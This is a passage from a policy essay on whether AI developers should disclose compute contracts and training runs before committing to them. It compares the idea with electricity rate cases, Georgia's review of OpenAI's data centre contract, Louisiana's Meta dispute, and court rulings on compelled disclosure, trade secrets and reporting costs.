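Drug regulation suggests that an earlier check would be better. The FDA steps in before a drug is first tested on people, years before it goes on sale. The AI equivalent would be a check before staff rely on a model, or before training starts. Amodei's November proposals include mandatory risk assessments at both points, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a 4 December draft by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, would require independent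 testing before the systems it covers are "used or deployed".

Training is easier to regulate than internal deployment, because a large run has a start date and a chip booking. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model may go from experiment to everyday tool without any clear moment of deployment. Unlike a drug trial, which begins with its first patient, engineers' reliance on a model may have no start date that the company can name.

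Neither licensing nor disclosure would by itself reveal a company that ignored the rule. A developer willing to hide a training run to avoid filing a report could also hide one to avoid applying for a license, and would have a stronger motive if it expected to be refused. Under either system, the regulator would need cloud bills, chip delivery records and whistleblowers to catch it.

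## Disclosure compared with rate-setting

A licensing agency decides whether a company may do something, and a rate-setting agency decides what it may charge. No American regulator sets prices for AI chips or cloud computing, but state utility commissions set prices for electricity. AI companies now want so much electricity that Georgia's commission has its staff review their power contracts before the parties sign them. This review is probably the closest thing in American law to requiring companies to disclose AI deals before committing to them.

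### The steps of a rate case

An electric utility usually has a legal monopoly on delivering power in its area, so its customers can't leave if it overcharges them. In return, a state commission regulates its prices to keep them "just and reasonable", mainly through a procedure called a rate case. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a Harvard study of power deals for data centres, points out that the utility opens the case and produces most of the evidence.

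Suppose a utility has $10 billion invested in power plants and lines, and the commission lets it earn 7 percent a year on that investment. It also has annual costs of $1.8 billion for fuel, wages, taxes and depreciation. It files its accounts and asks for revenue of $2.5 billion a year. It proposes how to divide this amount among households, businesses and factories, and drafts a tariff for each group, a standard contract that gives every customer in the group the same prices and terms.

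Discovery comes next. Commission staff, the state's consumer advocate, large industrial customers and sometimes environmental groups send the utility written questions and ask for documents. Unlike a plaintiff in court, they don't have to accuse it of anything first. They might then argue that investors would accept a 6.5 percent return, which would save customers $50 million a year, or that the utility has charged households for lines that serve factories.

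Experts for each side then submit written testimony, and lawyers cross-examine them before the commissioners or an administrative law judge, who hears evidence and recommends a decision. Many cases settle before the hearing. Otherwise the commission issues an order setting the revenue and each group's share. Courts seldom overturn its judgment about who should pay what. The prices stand until the next rate case, when the commission can refuse to make customers pay for spending it considers wasteful.

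A company has to reveal much more in a rate case than in a filing. The utility must defend its numbers to people whose job is to challenge them, and it usually can't raise its prices until they have finished. But the other parties work from records the utility keeps, which may be too voluminous to check. Martin and Peskoe give the example of FirstEnergy, which had labelled lobbying costs tied to political corruption as legitimate expenses. This went undetected in its rate cases, and federal auditors found it only with the help of a sting operation.

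### Filing first or complaining afterwards

States regulate electricity sales to final customers, including data centres. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale sales and interstate transmission under the Federal Power Act. The Act has different rules for new terms (section 205) and terms already in force (section 206).

| | Section 205: new terms | Section 206: terms in force |
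|---|---|---|
| Who opens the case | The utility, by filing | A customer, a state or FERC itself |
| Who must prove its case | The utility | Whoever wants the change |
| If FERC does nothing | The new terms take effect, normally after 60 days | The old terms stay |
| Refunds | FERC can suspend an increase for up to five months, then order refunds if it proves excessive | At most 15 months' worth, counted from no earlier than the complaint |

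Suppose a clause overcharges customers by $2 million a month. If FERC notices it in the section 205 filing, the utility must justify the clause or drop it. If a customer notices it three years after it took effect, the customer must prove that the clause is unreasonable, and customers cannot recover the $72 million they have already been overcharged.

In August 2024 FERC held a utility to its burden under section 205 when it rejected the utility's plan to demand larger upfront commitments from cryptocurrency miners. The utility had not shown that the miners were riskier than other customers of similar size. But FERC can also find an objection premature. A few months later it approved an agreement to build transmission for a data centre, although Ohio's consumer advocate thought the agreement's protections for other customers "unacceptably ambiguous". FERC said the advocate could object when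 someone proposed to shift the costs.

The Mobile-Sierra presumption, named after two 1956 Supreme Court cases, gives negotiated contracts extra protection. FERC must presume that a price two companies freely agreed on is just and reasonable, and may change it only if it seriously harms the public interest. In *Sierra*, a utility had agreed to sell power at a low price for years and then wanted more money. The Court held that a bad bargain did not justify raising the price unless the agreed price threatened the utility's ability to keep serving customers, put an excessive burden on other customers or discriminated unduly.

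In 2008 the Court applied the presumption to buyers who had locked in very high prices during the western power crisis of 2000 and 2001. An appeals court had held that the presumption applied only if FERC had first had a chance to review the contract without it, and the Supreme Court rejected that condition. Many of the sellers had FERC's general permission to charge market prices, so they reported their contracts only after signing. In 2010 the Court extended the presumption to challengers who had not signed the contract.

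The presumption has a good justification, since few lenders would finance a power plant if a regulator could rewrite its sales contract whenever prices moved. The argument is weaker when the contract harms outsiders, who took no part in the negotiations. The Court left room to change contracts that place an excessive burden on other customers, but outsiders have to know the terms to prove such a burden.

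Nothing like the Mobile-Sierra presumption applies to chip or cloud contracts, which have no rate regulator. If Congress created such a regulator and copied the presumption, it could change a signed contract only in extreme cases. That would make the case for disclosure before signing much stronger.

### What it costs a regulator not to know

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out the best a regulator can do when only the company knows its costs. If the regulator cares only about consumers, it should set the price at

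p = c + F(c)/f(c)

Here c is the cost per unit that the company reports, F(c) is the probability that the true cost is c or less, and f(c) is the probability density at c, which measures how likely costs near c are. The regulator also pays the company a lump sum or charges it a fee, and the amount depends on the price.

Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 6, and customers buy 20 − p units at a price of p. Then F(c) = (c − 2)/4 and f(c) = 1/4, so the price is 2c − 2. If the regulator knew a company's cost was 4, it would set the price at 4, and the company would sell 16 units and break even. Because the regulator doesn't know, the price is 6 and the company sells 14 units. It makes 28 on those sales, pays a fee of 4 and keeps 24. Economists call this profit an information rent because it comes purely from knowing something the regulator doesn't.

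| True cost | Price | Units sold | Profit on sales | Lump sum | Rent the company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 0 | Receives 56 | 56 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 16 | Receives 23 | 39 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 28 | Pays 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 36 | Pays 25 | 11 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 40 | Pays 40 | 0 |

The regulator can't raise the fee on the company with a cost of 4 by more than 1, or the company would do better by lying. If it claimed a cost of 5, it would sell 12 units at 8, make 48 and pay 25, which leaves 23. It earns 24 by telling the truth. High prices for high-cost companies reduce sales, but they also limit what a lower-cost company can gain by overstating its cost. A company with a cost of 6 sells only 10 units, so claiming that cost isn't very profitable.

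Consumers' gain can be measured as what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, adjusted for the lump sum. Averaged over all the possible costs, it is 128.7 if the regulator knows the company's cost. If the regulator believes whatever the company says, every company claims a cost of 6 and consumers gain 98. Baron and Myerson's scheme raises that to 100.7. So in this example the scheme recovers less than a tenth of what consumers lose when the regulator doesn't know the cost, and finding out the cost would help them far more.

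Partial information helps too. If discovery narrowed the cost to between 3 and 5, again with every value equally likely, the company with a cost of 4 would charge 5 and keep 14 instead of 24. The staff and experts in a rate case can be seen as narrowing the range of possible costs in this way.

The result depends on several assumptions. The regulator knows how much customers will buy at each price, and how likely each cost is. The company knows its own cost exactly and can't reduce it by working harder. The regulator can pay or charge lump sums, which real commissions seldom do, and it keeps its promises even after the company's choice has revealed the true cost. It also puts no value on the company's profit. A regulator that valued profit as much as consumers' gains would set the price at cost, even if that meant paying the company a large sum.

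A single number can't measure AI safety the way it can measure cost, since a model can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another, and its developer may not be sure of either. The regulator also has no price to adjust. Baron and Myerson's scheme works because companies with different costs prefer different combinations of price and payment. An AI regulator would need to offer options that lead careful and careless developers to choose differently, such as quicker release in exchange for unlimited liability. Like Grossman's warranty, that offer fails if victims can't trace the harm.

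The developer does know what a safety rule would cost it, and a safety regulator would like to know this too. A developer that wants to avoid a 30-day wait has good reason to exaggerate the expense, just as a utility has reason to exaggerate its costs. If the developer claimed that the wait would waste $300 million of computing, a regulator with the cloud contract could check the rental bill, then ask why the chips couldn't serve customers in the meantime. Contract disclosure therefore has a modest use in safety regulation.

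### Special contracts

Most customers pay a tariff set in a rate case. A very large customer may negotiate a special contract with the utility, which the commission usually has to approve separately.

A special contract can cost other customers money even if it doesn't mention them. Suppose the utility in the earlier example builds a $3 billion power plant for one data centre. At a 7 percent return and 30 years of depreciation, the plant costs $310 million in its first full year, before fuel. If the contract covers only $250 million of that, the utility can seek the other $60 million from its other customers in its next rate case. Spread over two million households, that is $30 a year each, with no explanation on the bill.

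Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 commission proceedings about data centre rates, 40 of them about special contracts. They found that commissions often approved these contracts in short orders with little analysis. Hardly anyone except the utility took part. Commissions routinely kept the terms secret, which made it harder to object. Other customers also had little reason to spend money on lawyers, because the contract would affect their bills only indirectly and later. Commission staff sometimes raised the problem but lacked the time to redo the utility's calculations.

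This is good evidence that the reviews were weak, but weaker evidence that the contracts were bad, since a short order can approve a fair contract and the authors could not see most of the terms. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, the industry replies that Virginia's legislative auditors found that data centres there paid their full cost of service. The same auditors expected growing demand from data centres to raise costs for all customers, because existing rates were not designed for large, sudden costs caused by a few customers. Both findings can be true, since a data centre may pay its share under a formula that is out of date.

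Duke Energy is the clearest example of a utility planning to shift costs. Facing a cheaper competitor, it offered one large customer a new contract worth $325 million less than the old one, and its internal documents described a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers. The competitor, rather than regulators, uncovered these documents, because its antitrust suit against Duke gave it discovery rights and a strong reason to use them.

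Kentucky's commission recently rejected a special contract between a utility and a cryptocurrency company. Its guidelines require it to find that a discounted price covers the extra cost of serving the customer, and it did not believe the utility's forecasts. Industrial customers, environmental groups and the state's attorney general had all argued against the contract. Martin and Peskoe recommend guidelines like Kentucky's but add that no rule can make officials read a filing critically. Mississippi, by contrast, has a law that removes regulators' authority to review contracts between utilities and data centres.

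### Georgia and OpenAI

In January 2025, the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Revisions to Georgia Power Company's Rules and Regulations* required the state's largest utility to file each contract with a new customer of 100 megawatts or more within 30 days after signing it. In April 2025, the commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company's Revision to Rules and Regulations* also required a filing at least 30 days before signing.

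The April order makes the reason fairly clear. Each large customer must pay the higher of the ordinary tariff and a minimum bill. If it leaves early, it still owes the minimum bills for the rest of the contract. The commission can raise the tariff later but not the minimum bill, which is fixed when the contract is signed. Georgia Power had shown staff its general method for calculating minimum bills, and staff thought it reasonable in concept. But they could not tell whether the amounts would be adequate without seeing what the company had negotiated.

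If staff do nothing for 30 days, the contract counts as approved. If they object, it still counts as approved unless the commissioners act within another 30 days. In licensing terminology, this is a filing with a right to object.

The seventh contract under these rules was by far the most closely watched. On 15 July 2026 Georgia Power submitted a 100-page unsigned contract to supply power to OpenAI's planned data centre in Effingham County, near Savannah, according to The Current (2026), a local news site. The site would need about 3,200 megawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. A week later, while the review was still under way, Georgia Power (2026) announced the project. A regulator can in theory still reject an unsigned contract after such an announcement, but doing so would disappoint everyone who had welcomed the jobs.

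On 13 August, the day before the deadline, the commission's director of utilities told commissioners that staff would object "unless the company agrees to certain changes". AJC (2026), Atlanta's main newspaper, reported that this would have been the first objection under the rules. Georgia Power then agreed to count the contract as filed on 27 July, which moved the deadline to 26 August, as The Current's *The Tide* (2026) reported. Staff had 42 days instead of 30 only because the company consented.

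Staff and the company settled about an hour before the new deadline. In a joint letter published by the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026), staff said they did not object, and Georgia Power accepted several new terms:

- If a large data centre leaves early, Georgia Power will not ask customers below 100 megawatts to cover the resulting shortfall in revenue.
- It will tell the commission within 15 days when such a customer gives notice.
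- It will publish a summary of each contract when it files one for review, and a report on its data centre customers twice a year.

It also promised that revenue from large customers would hold down a typical household's monthly bill by at least $15 from 2029 to 2031, up from at least $8.50. According to AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*, base rates will be that much lower than they would otherwise have been, which doesn't mean that bills will fall.

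The shortfall promise is defined precisely and rather narrowly. Suppose Georgia Power forecasts that serving all its large data centres will cost $30 billion over their contracts. One of them leaves, total revenue comes to $26 billion, and exit payments and resold capacity cover $3 billion of the gap. Households and small businesses can't be made to pay the remaining $1 billion, and the commission decides whether other large customers must.

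But the definition uses *forecast* costs. If a new power plant goes far over budget, the commission can raise the tariff for a data centre that stays, but one that leaves owes only its minimum bills, which Georgia Power set from the forecast. The shortfall would not include the extra cost, so the promise might not cover it. *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026), from the New Orleans public radio station WWNO, reports that one gas plant for a Meta data centre in Louisiana is already 63 percent over its original estimate.

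This is still the best real-world evidence that early filing can change an AI company's contract terms, or at least its supplier's. Staff saw the terms, threatened to object and got concessions in six weeks without a hearing. It is less clear how much the filing rule contributed. Voters angry about electricity prices had removed two commissioners the year before, and the size of the project drew attention that the first six contracts had not. Staff had not objected to any of those six. The new promise also covers those earlier data centre customers, which suggests that a regulator with leverage over the latest deal can improve the protection on deals already signed.

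CBS News' *Georgia Power gets clearance to serve OpenAI's massive AI data center* notes that the contract also passed without a public vote. The NRDC (2026), an environmental group, had asked for a commission vote on any contract above a threshold such as 500 megawatts or $1 billion of investment. Its letter warned that waiting until the next rate case may be too late, because either the utility or its customers will have to bear the costs of a bad contract. Commissioner Peter Hubbard, a Democrat, had said in August that the terms he had seen did not protect customers well enough. After the settlement, commissioners from both parties supported the contract.

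Outsiders could not judge for themselves because the public copy was entirely blank. The final contract is secret too. Haswell (2026), in *Executed Large Load Contract Filing*, submitted it for Georgia Power the day after staff cleared it. Advocates had time and expertise but could comment only on what such a contract should contain. Alabama adopted its own data centre rules in October, but a critic quoted by Pillion (2026), in *Alabama’s New Data Center Rules Still Leave Customers in the Dark*, said the most important numbers remain secret there too.

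An AI safety office with the same filing would have learned that OpenAI expected 3,210 megawatts of supply, in phases from 2028 to 2032. At 1 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is enough for 1.6 to 3.2 million chips. The office would have known this roughly two years before the first chips switched on, but it would not have known which models they would run.

### Louisiana and Meta

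In Louisiana the dispute is about whether regulators should see the AI company's own numbers. Entergy, the state's largest utility, wants to build seven more gas plants for Meta's data centre in Richland Parish. The state's commission approved three plants for the site in August 2025 by four votes to one, after Entergy settled with several of the groups involved. WWNO's *Entergy’s plan to power new Meta data center gets regulatory approval* (2025) quotes a consumer advocate complaining that the settlement left customers "at the mercy of a non-public contract between two corporations". According to WBRZ's *PSC OKs 3 new Entergy plants to power Meta AI center*, the dissenting commissioner, Davante Lewis, said there were many things he "just cannot verify".

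The number of plants depends on how much power Meta will use. Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked for a subpoena to make Meta show how it had calculated its power use, along with its investment and jobs figures. On 10 July 2026 the administrative law judge, Melanie Verzwyvelt, largely agreed. According to WWNO's *Judge sends Meta subpoena fight to full Public Service Commission* (2026), Meta, which was not a party to the case, argued that the figures were trade secrets and that opponents could already question Entergy. The groups replied that Entergy "just took" Meta's numbers.

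Verzwyvelt ruled for the groups again on 4 August. She found that Entergy did not have the data behind Meta's forecast, so questioning Entergy would not have produced it. She also found that Meta had not proved the documents were trade secrets, and that existing confidentiality rules could protect them. The commission's staff had opposed the subpoena, according to Biz New Orleans' *Judge Rejects Meta Challenge in Hyperion Case*. On 12 August the commissioners rejected her ruling three to one, according to WWNO's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026).

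Paul Arbaje of the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the parties, writes in The Lens (2026) that his group and the Alliance appealed to a state court in late September. He also says the commissioners gave no reasons for reversing the judge, either at the meeting or in their written order. WWNO's reporting independently confirms the judge's order and the vote, but the claim that the commissioners gave no reasons comes from Arbaje.

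The deal's benefits are sensitive to the forecast. Entergy says Meta will pay the full cost of its service and that other customers will gain about $2.65 billion over 20 years. An expert for the challengers testified that this gain would disappear if Entergy's assumptions were off by 3.5 percent. Arbaje also cites Entergy's estimate that about a quarter of the $13.6 billion cost of the new plants and batteries, or $3.4 billion, would remain unpaid when Meta's contract ends. Entergy answered that it could use the first three plants to replace old ones if Meta left. This is reasonable if the state will need that much power anyway, but less so for ten plants than for three.

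Around the time the commission approved the first plants, Meta moved 80 percent of the data centre to an entity backed by the investment firm Blue Owl. The law group Earthjustice, which represents the challengers, said the arrangement let Meta leave after four years instead of 15, according to The Star's *Louisiana utility regulator denies request for probe of Meta data center deal* (2026). Entergy says the power contract is irrevocable and has a parent company guarantee. 10/12 Industry Report's *Regulators say Meta data center ownership shift doesn’t warrant investigation* notes that staff found nothing that called for action and the commission declined to investigate. Entergy may well be right, but a regulator that reviews a power contract can miss a private financing deal that changes who backs the contract, so a disclosure rule would have to cover related agreements too.

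There is also reason to doubt the review's independence. Records obtained for WWNO's *Tracked changes* (2026) show that an Entergy executive wrote motions that commissioners adopted as their own in two proceedings, including the one that approved the first Meta plants. A policy adopted in December 2025 lets utilities skip a rule meant to make them look for the cheapest option. Three other groups are suing over that policy. On 2 December they asked a judge to stop the commission from using it before the vote on the seven plants, expected on 16 December.

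### Who is there to object

In Kentucky, opponents with money at stake argued against a contract and the commission rejected it. In most of the proceedings Martin and Peskoe studied, nobody like that opposed the contracts, and commissions approved them with barely any analysis. Georgia's staff had access to the contract and the right to object, and used both. The groups in Louisiana had standing and a judge on their side, but the commissioners still kept the documents from them. A filing is useful only if someone has the time, staff and standing to contest it and the officials who decide are willing to listen.

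AI deals would attract fewer objectors than power contracts do. Electricity customers know that a bad contract could raise their bills, and many states pay an advocate to represent them. A person who might someday be harmed by a badly tested model has no bill that would show the effect and probably no standing. The developer's competitors might object to an exclusive chip contract, but they would do so to get the chips. Congress could create a public advocate for AI safety with access to confidential filings, although state consumer advocates already can't keep up with special contracts.

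A rule for AI contracts could copy Georgia's 30-day filing but let staff extend the period without asking the company. It should also let staff demand documents from every company whose plans the contract depends on. Under Louisiana's approach, a regulator reviewing a cloud provider's contract could question the provider at length without ever seeing the developer's reasons for wanting the capacity.

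The rule would also have to match the number of filings to the staff available. Georgia's staff handled seven contracts in about 16 months, and the OpenAI contract took six weeks and many meetings with the company. A national office that received every AI contract above, say, $100 million could get seven in a month.

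## Legal limits, confidentiality and cost

American agencies can demand documents from a company without accusing it of anything, largely because of the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered several salt companies to stop certain trade practices, and they had filed reports to show that they were obeying. When the FTC later told them to file more reports, they did not comply. The Court sided with the FTC, holding that an agency responsible for enforcing a law may ask companies for assurance that they are obeying it.

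Under United States v. Morton Salt Co. (1950), a demand for information is lawful if the agency has authority to make it, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is reasonably relevant. The FTC had never used its reporting power this way, but the Supreme Court said an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused. A letter asking a developer to list every planned training run above 10^26 FLOP would probably meet this test if Congress had authorized an agency to collect that information.

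*Morton Salt* is a weaker basis for a standing duty to report, because the salt companies had already broken the law and the FTC had written to them by name. A rule requiring every large developer to report each quarter goes further. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a similar law, which made banks report cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not anyone suspected the customer. This is probably the best precedent for a compute report, which would also cover a few definite facts and apply only above a threshold.

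### Two blanket demands that failed

California used to require charities to give the state attorney general the names and addresses of donors who had contributed more than $5,000 in a year. State law kept the lists confidential, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The US Supreme Court struck the rule down 6–3 in *Americans for Prosperity Found. v. Bonta*. Chief Justice John Roberts called it a "dragnet for sensitive donor information" that would matter in only a few cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules California may not force Koch-backed charity to reveal its* (2021). The state had earlier failed to enforce the requirement, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Upholds Freedom of Association*.

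The decision rests on freedom of association. In 1958 the Court let the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, withhold its membership list from Alabama because members whose names became public had lost jobs and received threats, as the Congressional Research Service (2021) recounts. Disclosing a cloud contract would not expose members in this way, so a developer could not simply make the same argument. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor suggested in her dissent that the decision could affect more than charities, according to SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021).

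A New York case is closer to AI contracts because it concerned ordinary business records. A 2018 city law would have required platforms such as Airbnb to hand over data on their hosts every month, including addresses, short bookings and fees. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.*, Judge Paul Engelmayer (2019) blocked the law a month before it was due to take effect. He found it "devoid of any tailoring" and compared it to sending every platform an identical subpoena each month, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Engelmayer Enjoins on Fourth Amendment Grounds City Law*. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protected the companies' own records in this case (Data Protection Report, 2019). AI developers and cloud providers could claim the same protection.

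Engelmayer also objected that a platform had no neutral forum to challenge a demand before the monthly deadline, according to Fortune's *Airbnb Wins Preliminary Ruling Blocking NYC Demand for Data* (2019). He followed a 2015 Supreme Court decision about police inspections of hotel guest registers. His ruling was preliminary and binds no other court. The city settled with Airbnb in 2020 and replaced the monthly demand with narrower quarterly reports.

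An AI rule could avoid the problem of scope fairly easily. BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and each would have reported only its own plans, whereas California was collecting donor lists from tens of thousands of charities. A rule that made cloud providers report on every customer would look much more like New York's.

It would be harder to show that the regulator uses what it collects. An AI safety office with no legal standard for judging a chip purchase might leave the reports unused, which is roughly what California did with its donor lists. The office could protect itself by recording which filings led to questions, inspections or warnings. If none had after three years, the rule would be difficult to defend in court and probably not worth keeping.

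Letting companies object would complicate a filing with a waiting period. If the waiting period pauses while a judge hears the objection, a company in a hurry to sign will hardly ever object, but if it keeps running, a company could object simply to use up the time. One solution is to require a short form that starts the waiting period, and to let companies contest only the regulator's follow-up questions. The judge could then extend the period if the objection had no merit.

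### Facts and opinions

Companies have also argued that reporting rules compel speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts are fairly lenient about rules that make a business state plain facts about what it sells, but stricter when it has to give an opinion.

In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against the state twice on First Amendment grounds. One case concerned a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The other concerned a law that made online businesses assess whether their services could harm children, and give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The state pointed out that the assessments would stay confidential, but the court did not accept that this made the First Amendment irrelevant, so keeping filings private may not be enough to protect a disclosure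 law.

Pre-commitment disclosure is easier to defend in court than much of what AI safety laws already require, because it covers facts such as the price of a contract, the number of chips and the start date of a training run. The quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk in California and New York are closer to the child-safety assessments, because the company has to judge how dangerous its own product is. The states could reply that people disagree much less about the harm of mass deaths than about what children should not read, and that the summaries concern what a model can do rather than what people say online. That is a reasonable reply, but a judge might still see the two kinds of report as similar.

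In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

### Trade secrets

The main precedent on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned research data that Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. A 1972 law promised to keep companies' trade secrets confidential, but in 1978 Congress allowed the agency to publish health and safety data and to use one company's research when judging another's product. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it breaks a promise to protect them. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after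 the 1978 change, because it then knew what the agency might do with the data.

Legislators who want to publish AI filings should therefore say so before the first one arrives, though even that may not be enough. Monsanto received permission to sell a dangerous product in return. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Court said that selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit the government can trade for a company's property. A licensing agency could rely on the pesticide case fairly comfortably, since it would give developers permission to release a model. An office that only received filings would give them nothing, so its lawyers would have to argue that selling a frontier model is a special benefit, as selling a pesticide is.

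These cases are mainly about publishing secrets or giving them to competitors. A regulator that reads a contract and keeps it confidential takes much less from the company. Federal public records law exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure, and California's SB 53 does the same for incident reports and summaries of internal risk. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets in published documents if they describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

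### Leaks

Files can become public even when the law promises confidentiality. The Institute for Justice (2021), which supported the charities that won *Bonta*, complained that the donor lists were "easily available to anyone with an internet connection". The institute had taken a side, but the trial judge had also found that the state mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 confidential lists on its website.

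Thieves also target financial filings. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole unpublished earnings announcements, which traders used to make more than $4 million. An unsigned contract between Anthropic and a listed chip supplier would be at least as useful to a trader. Pre-commitment disclosure is riskier than ordinary filing in this respect, because the regulator has the information before the market does.

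A competitor would be more interested in the plans, especially for a new pre-training run. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers send such details to regulators through the secure channels that auditors already use, or show them to outsiders under confidentiality agreements. A developer could also tell regulators immediately how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell the public after a short delay.

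The simplest protection is to collect less. A report giving the number of chips, the price and the dates would embarrass a company if it leaked, and might weaken its position with the next supplier. A theft of model weights would be more serious, because the thief would have the model itself. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department demand weights, so the department would need much stronger security than an office that stores contracts. A regulator could also read the most sensitive papers on the company's premises and take away only its notes.

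### Private filing or publication

Publication lets many people check a report, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's safety framework and journalists did with Anthropic's prospectus. A regulator that receives secret reports may ignore them without anyone noticing. Outsiders can contribute little when they cannot see the terms, as with the sealed power contracts in Georgia and elsewhere.

Companies write more carefully for the public than for a regulator, and publishing prices can raise them. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete producers charged, hoping that buyers would shop around. Within a year prices had risen by 15 to 20 percent, probably because each seller could now see when a rival was undercutting it. Only a few companies sell advanced AI chips, so publishing contract prices could have the same effect.

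A rule could therefore require that the regulator receive the full contract and that a short public notice name the parties, the type of deal and its rough size. Publishing anonymous totals would work less well when there are only a handful of developers, because most people in the industry would guess which unnamed company had reserved, for example, two million chips.

The public notice could also wait until the parties have signed. This would protect the negotiations, and outsiders would still learn of the deal much sooner than most do now.

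### The merger form that cost too much

The government lost a case about the cost of reporting. In 2024 all five FTC commissioners, Democrats and Republicans, voted to lengthen the merger form. The new version asked for about twenty more kinds of information, such as the reasons for the deal, the companies' supply relationships and their organisation charts. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and in February 2026 Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the rule in *Chamber of Commerce v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

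The government estimated that the average time to complete the form rose from 37 hours to 105. At $583 an hour for executives and lawyers, the extra 68 hours cost $39,644 per filing. Companies made 3,515 filings in fiscal 2023, so the total came to about $139.3 million a year. The Chamber thought the burden was much higher, and had estimated about 242 extra hours for an earlier, longer draft. Kernodle ruled for the Chamber even using the government's figures.

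The law lets the FTC demand what is "necessary and appropriate" for judging a merger. Kernodle read this to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs. The FTC said the longer form would catch more harmful mergers and save its staff time. Asked repeatedly, its lawyers could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the old form had missed and the new one would have stopped. They cited a study of hospital mergers that had raised prices, but the agency had already investigated those mergers in depth before allowing them. The time savings would have come from the 8 percent or so of mergers that the agencies look into, while the other 92 percent of filers would have paid to complete a longer form that the agencies did not need.

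The FTC had called the demand for evidence of a specific past merger "an insanely lofty standard". When it asked Kernodle to suspend his ruling, it argued that he had applied the wrong test, according to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026). The FTC's complaint has some force, because an agency can hardly show what it would have learned from documents it never received. If catching a harmful merger early saved $130 million, as in the invented example used earlier, the longer form would only need to catch slightly more than one extra merger a year to cover its cost.

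Kernodle also faulted the FTC for dismissing cheaper methods, such as asking for more documents only when a merger looked suspicious. The FTC replied that these second requests cost a company $4.3 million on average. At that price, the longer form would have to prevent about 32 second requests a year to save as much as the $139.3 million it costs, ignoring the cost of delay. The agencies issued only 41 in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity And Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*. A reduction that large seems unlikely, and the FTC had not claimed one.

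The appeals court has not decided the case. On 19 March it refused to keep the longer form in force during the appeal, so companies went back to the old one. On 8 May the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Letter re HSR Rule Litigation* (2026) urged the FTC to pursue the appeal vigorously. On 18 May the government instead asked the court to pause the appeal, and the court agreed to do so until 31 December, according to Baker Botts' *FTC Delays Ongoing HSR Litigation Leaving Current Form In Place* (2026). The National Law Review reported in November that the appeal was still on hold. Meanwhile, the agencies can ask merging companies to provide similar information voluntarily, or seek it through a second request, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)* (2026).

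The agencies have now read more than 3,000 filings on the longer form. When they propose a replacement, they should be able to identify any harmful merger that the longer form exposed and the old form would have missed.

For AI, the ruling matters most where Congress uses similar wording and leaves the details to an agency. Legislators can avoid the test by writing the reporting duties into the law, as California did with much of SB 53. An AI agency would also have a much lower cost to justify. BIS expected its compute rule to take 5,000 hours a year, which would cost about $2.9 million at the FTC's hourly rate, or about $194,000 each if 15 companies shared it equally. But BIS would have had no more proof of benefits than the FTC did.

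The ruling also leaves intact the best evidence for early filing, Wollmann's dialysis study, which is about purchases that nobody had to report. Morgan Lewis' *Federal District Court in Texas Invalidates 'New' HSR Premerger Reporting Rules* (2026) notes that the longer form changed what companies had to report but not which mergers they had to report. Together, the ruling and the study favour asking more companies for a short form over asking the same companies for a long one.

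### Reading what arrives

Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a requirement the Supreme Court upheld in 1974. The threshold has never been raised, although $10,000 was worth several times as much then, and banks now file about 20 million of these reports a year. Nobody can read that many, so investigators search them when they already have a name. That helps them trace money, but an AI safety office needs to notice plans it has never heard of. Congress handled mergers better by tying the filing threshold to economic growth.

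The filing threshold strongly affects how many staff an office needs. Suppose an office receives 90 filings a year, spends two days on each and examines a tenth of them for another 30 days. That takes 450 working days, or about two people. If a lower threshold brought in 3,000 filings, the same process would take 15,000 days, or nearly 70 people. A new office might not get that many staff, and would probably end up reviewing every filing poorly.

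Merger regulators keep the work manageable by asking for detail in stages. Companies reported about 2,000 mergers in fiscal 2025. The agencies opened an initial investigation into 9.7 percent of them, sent second requests in 2.1 percent and took enforcement action in 18 cases. An AI office could do the same, requiring a short form for every large contract or training run and asking further questions about a few. It would need staff who can judge which filings to question, and people who understand both chip contracts and model training are expensive to hire.

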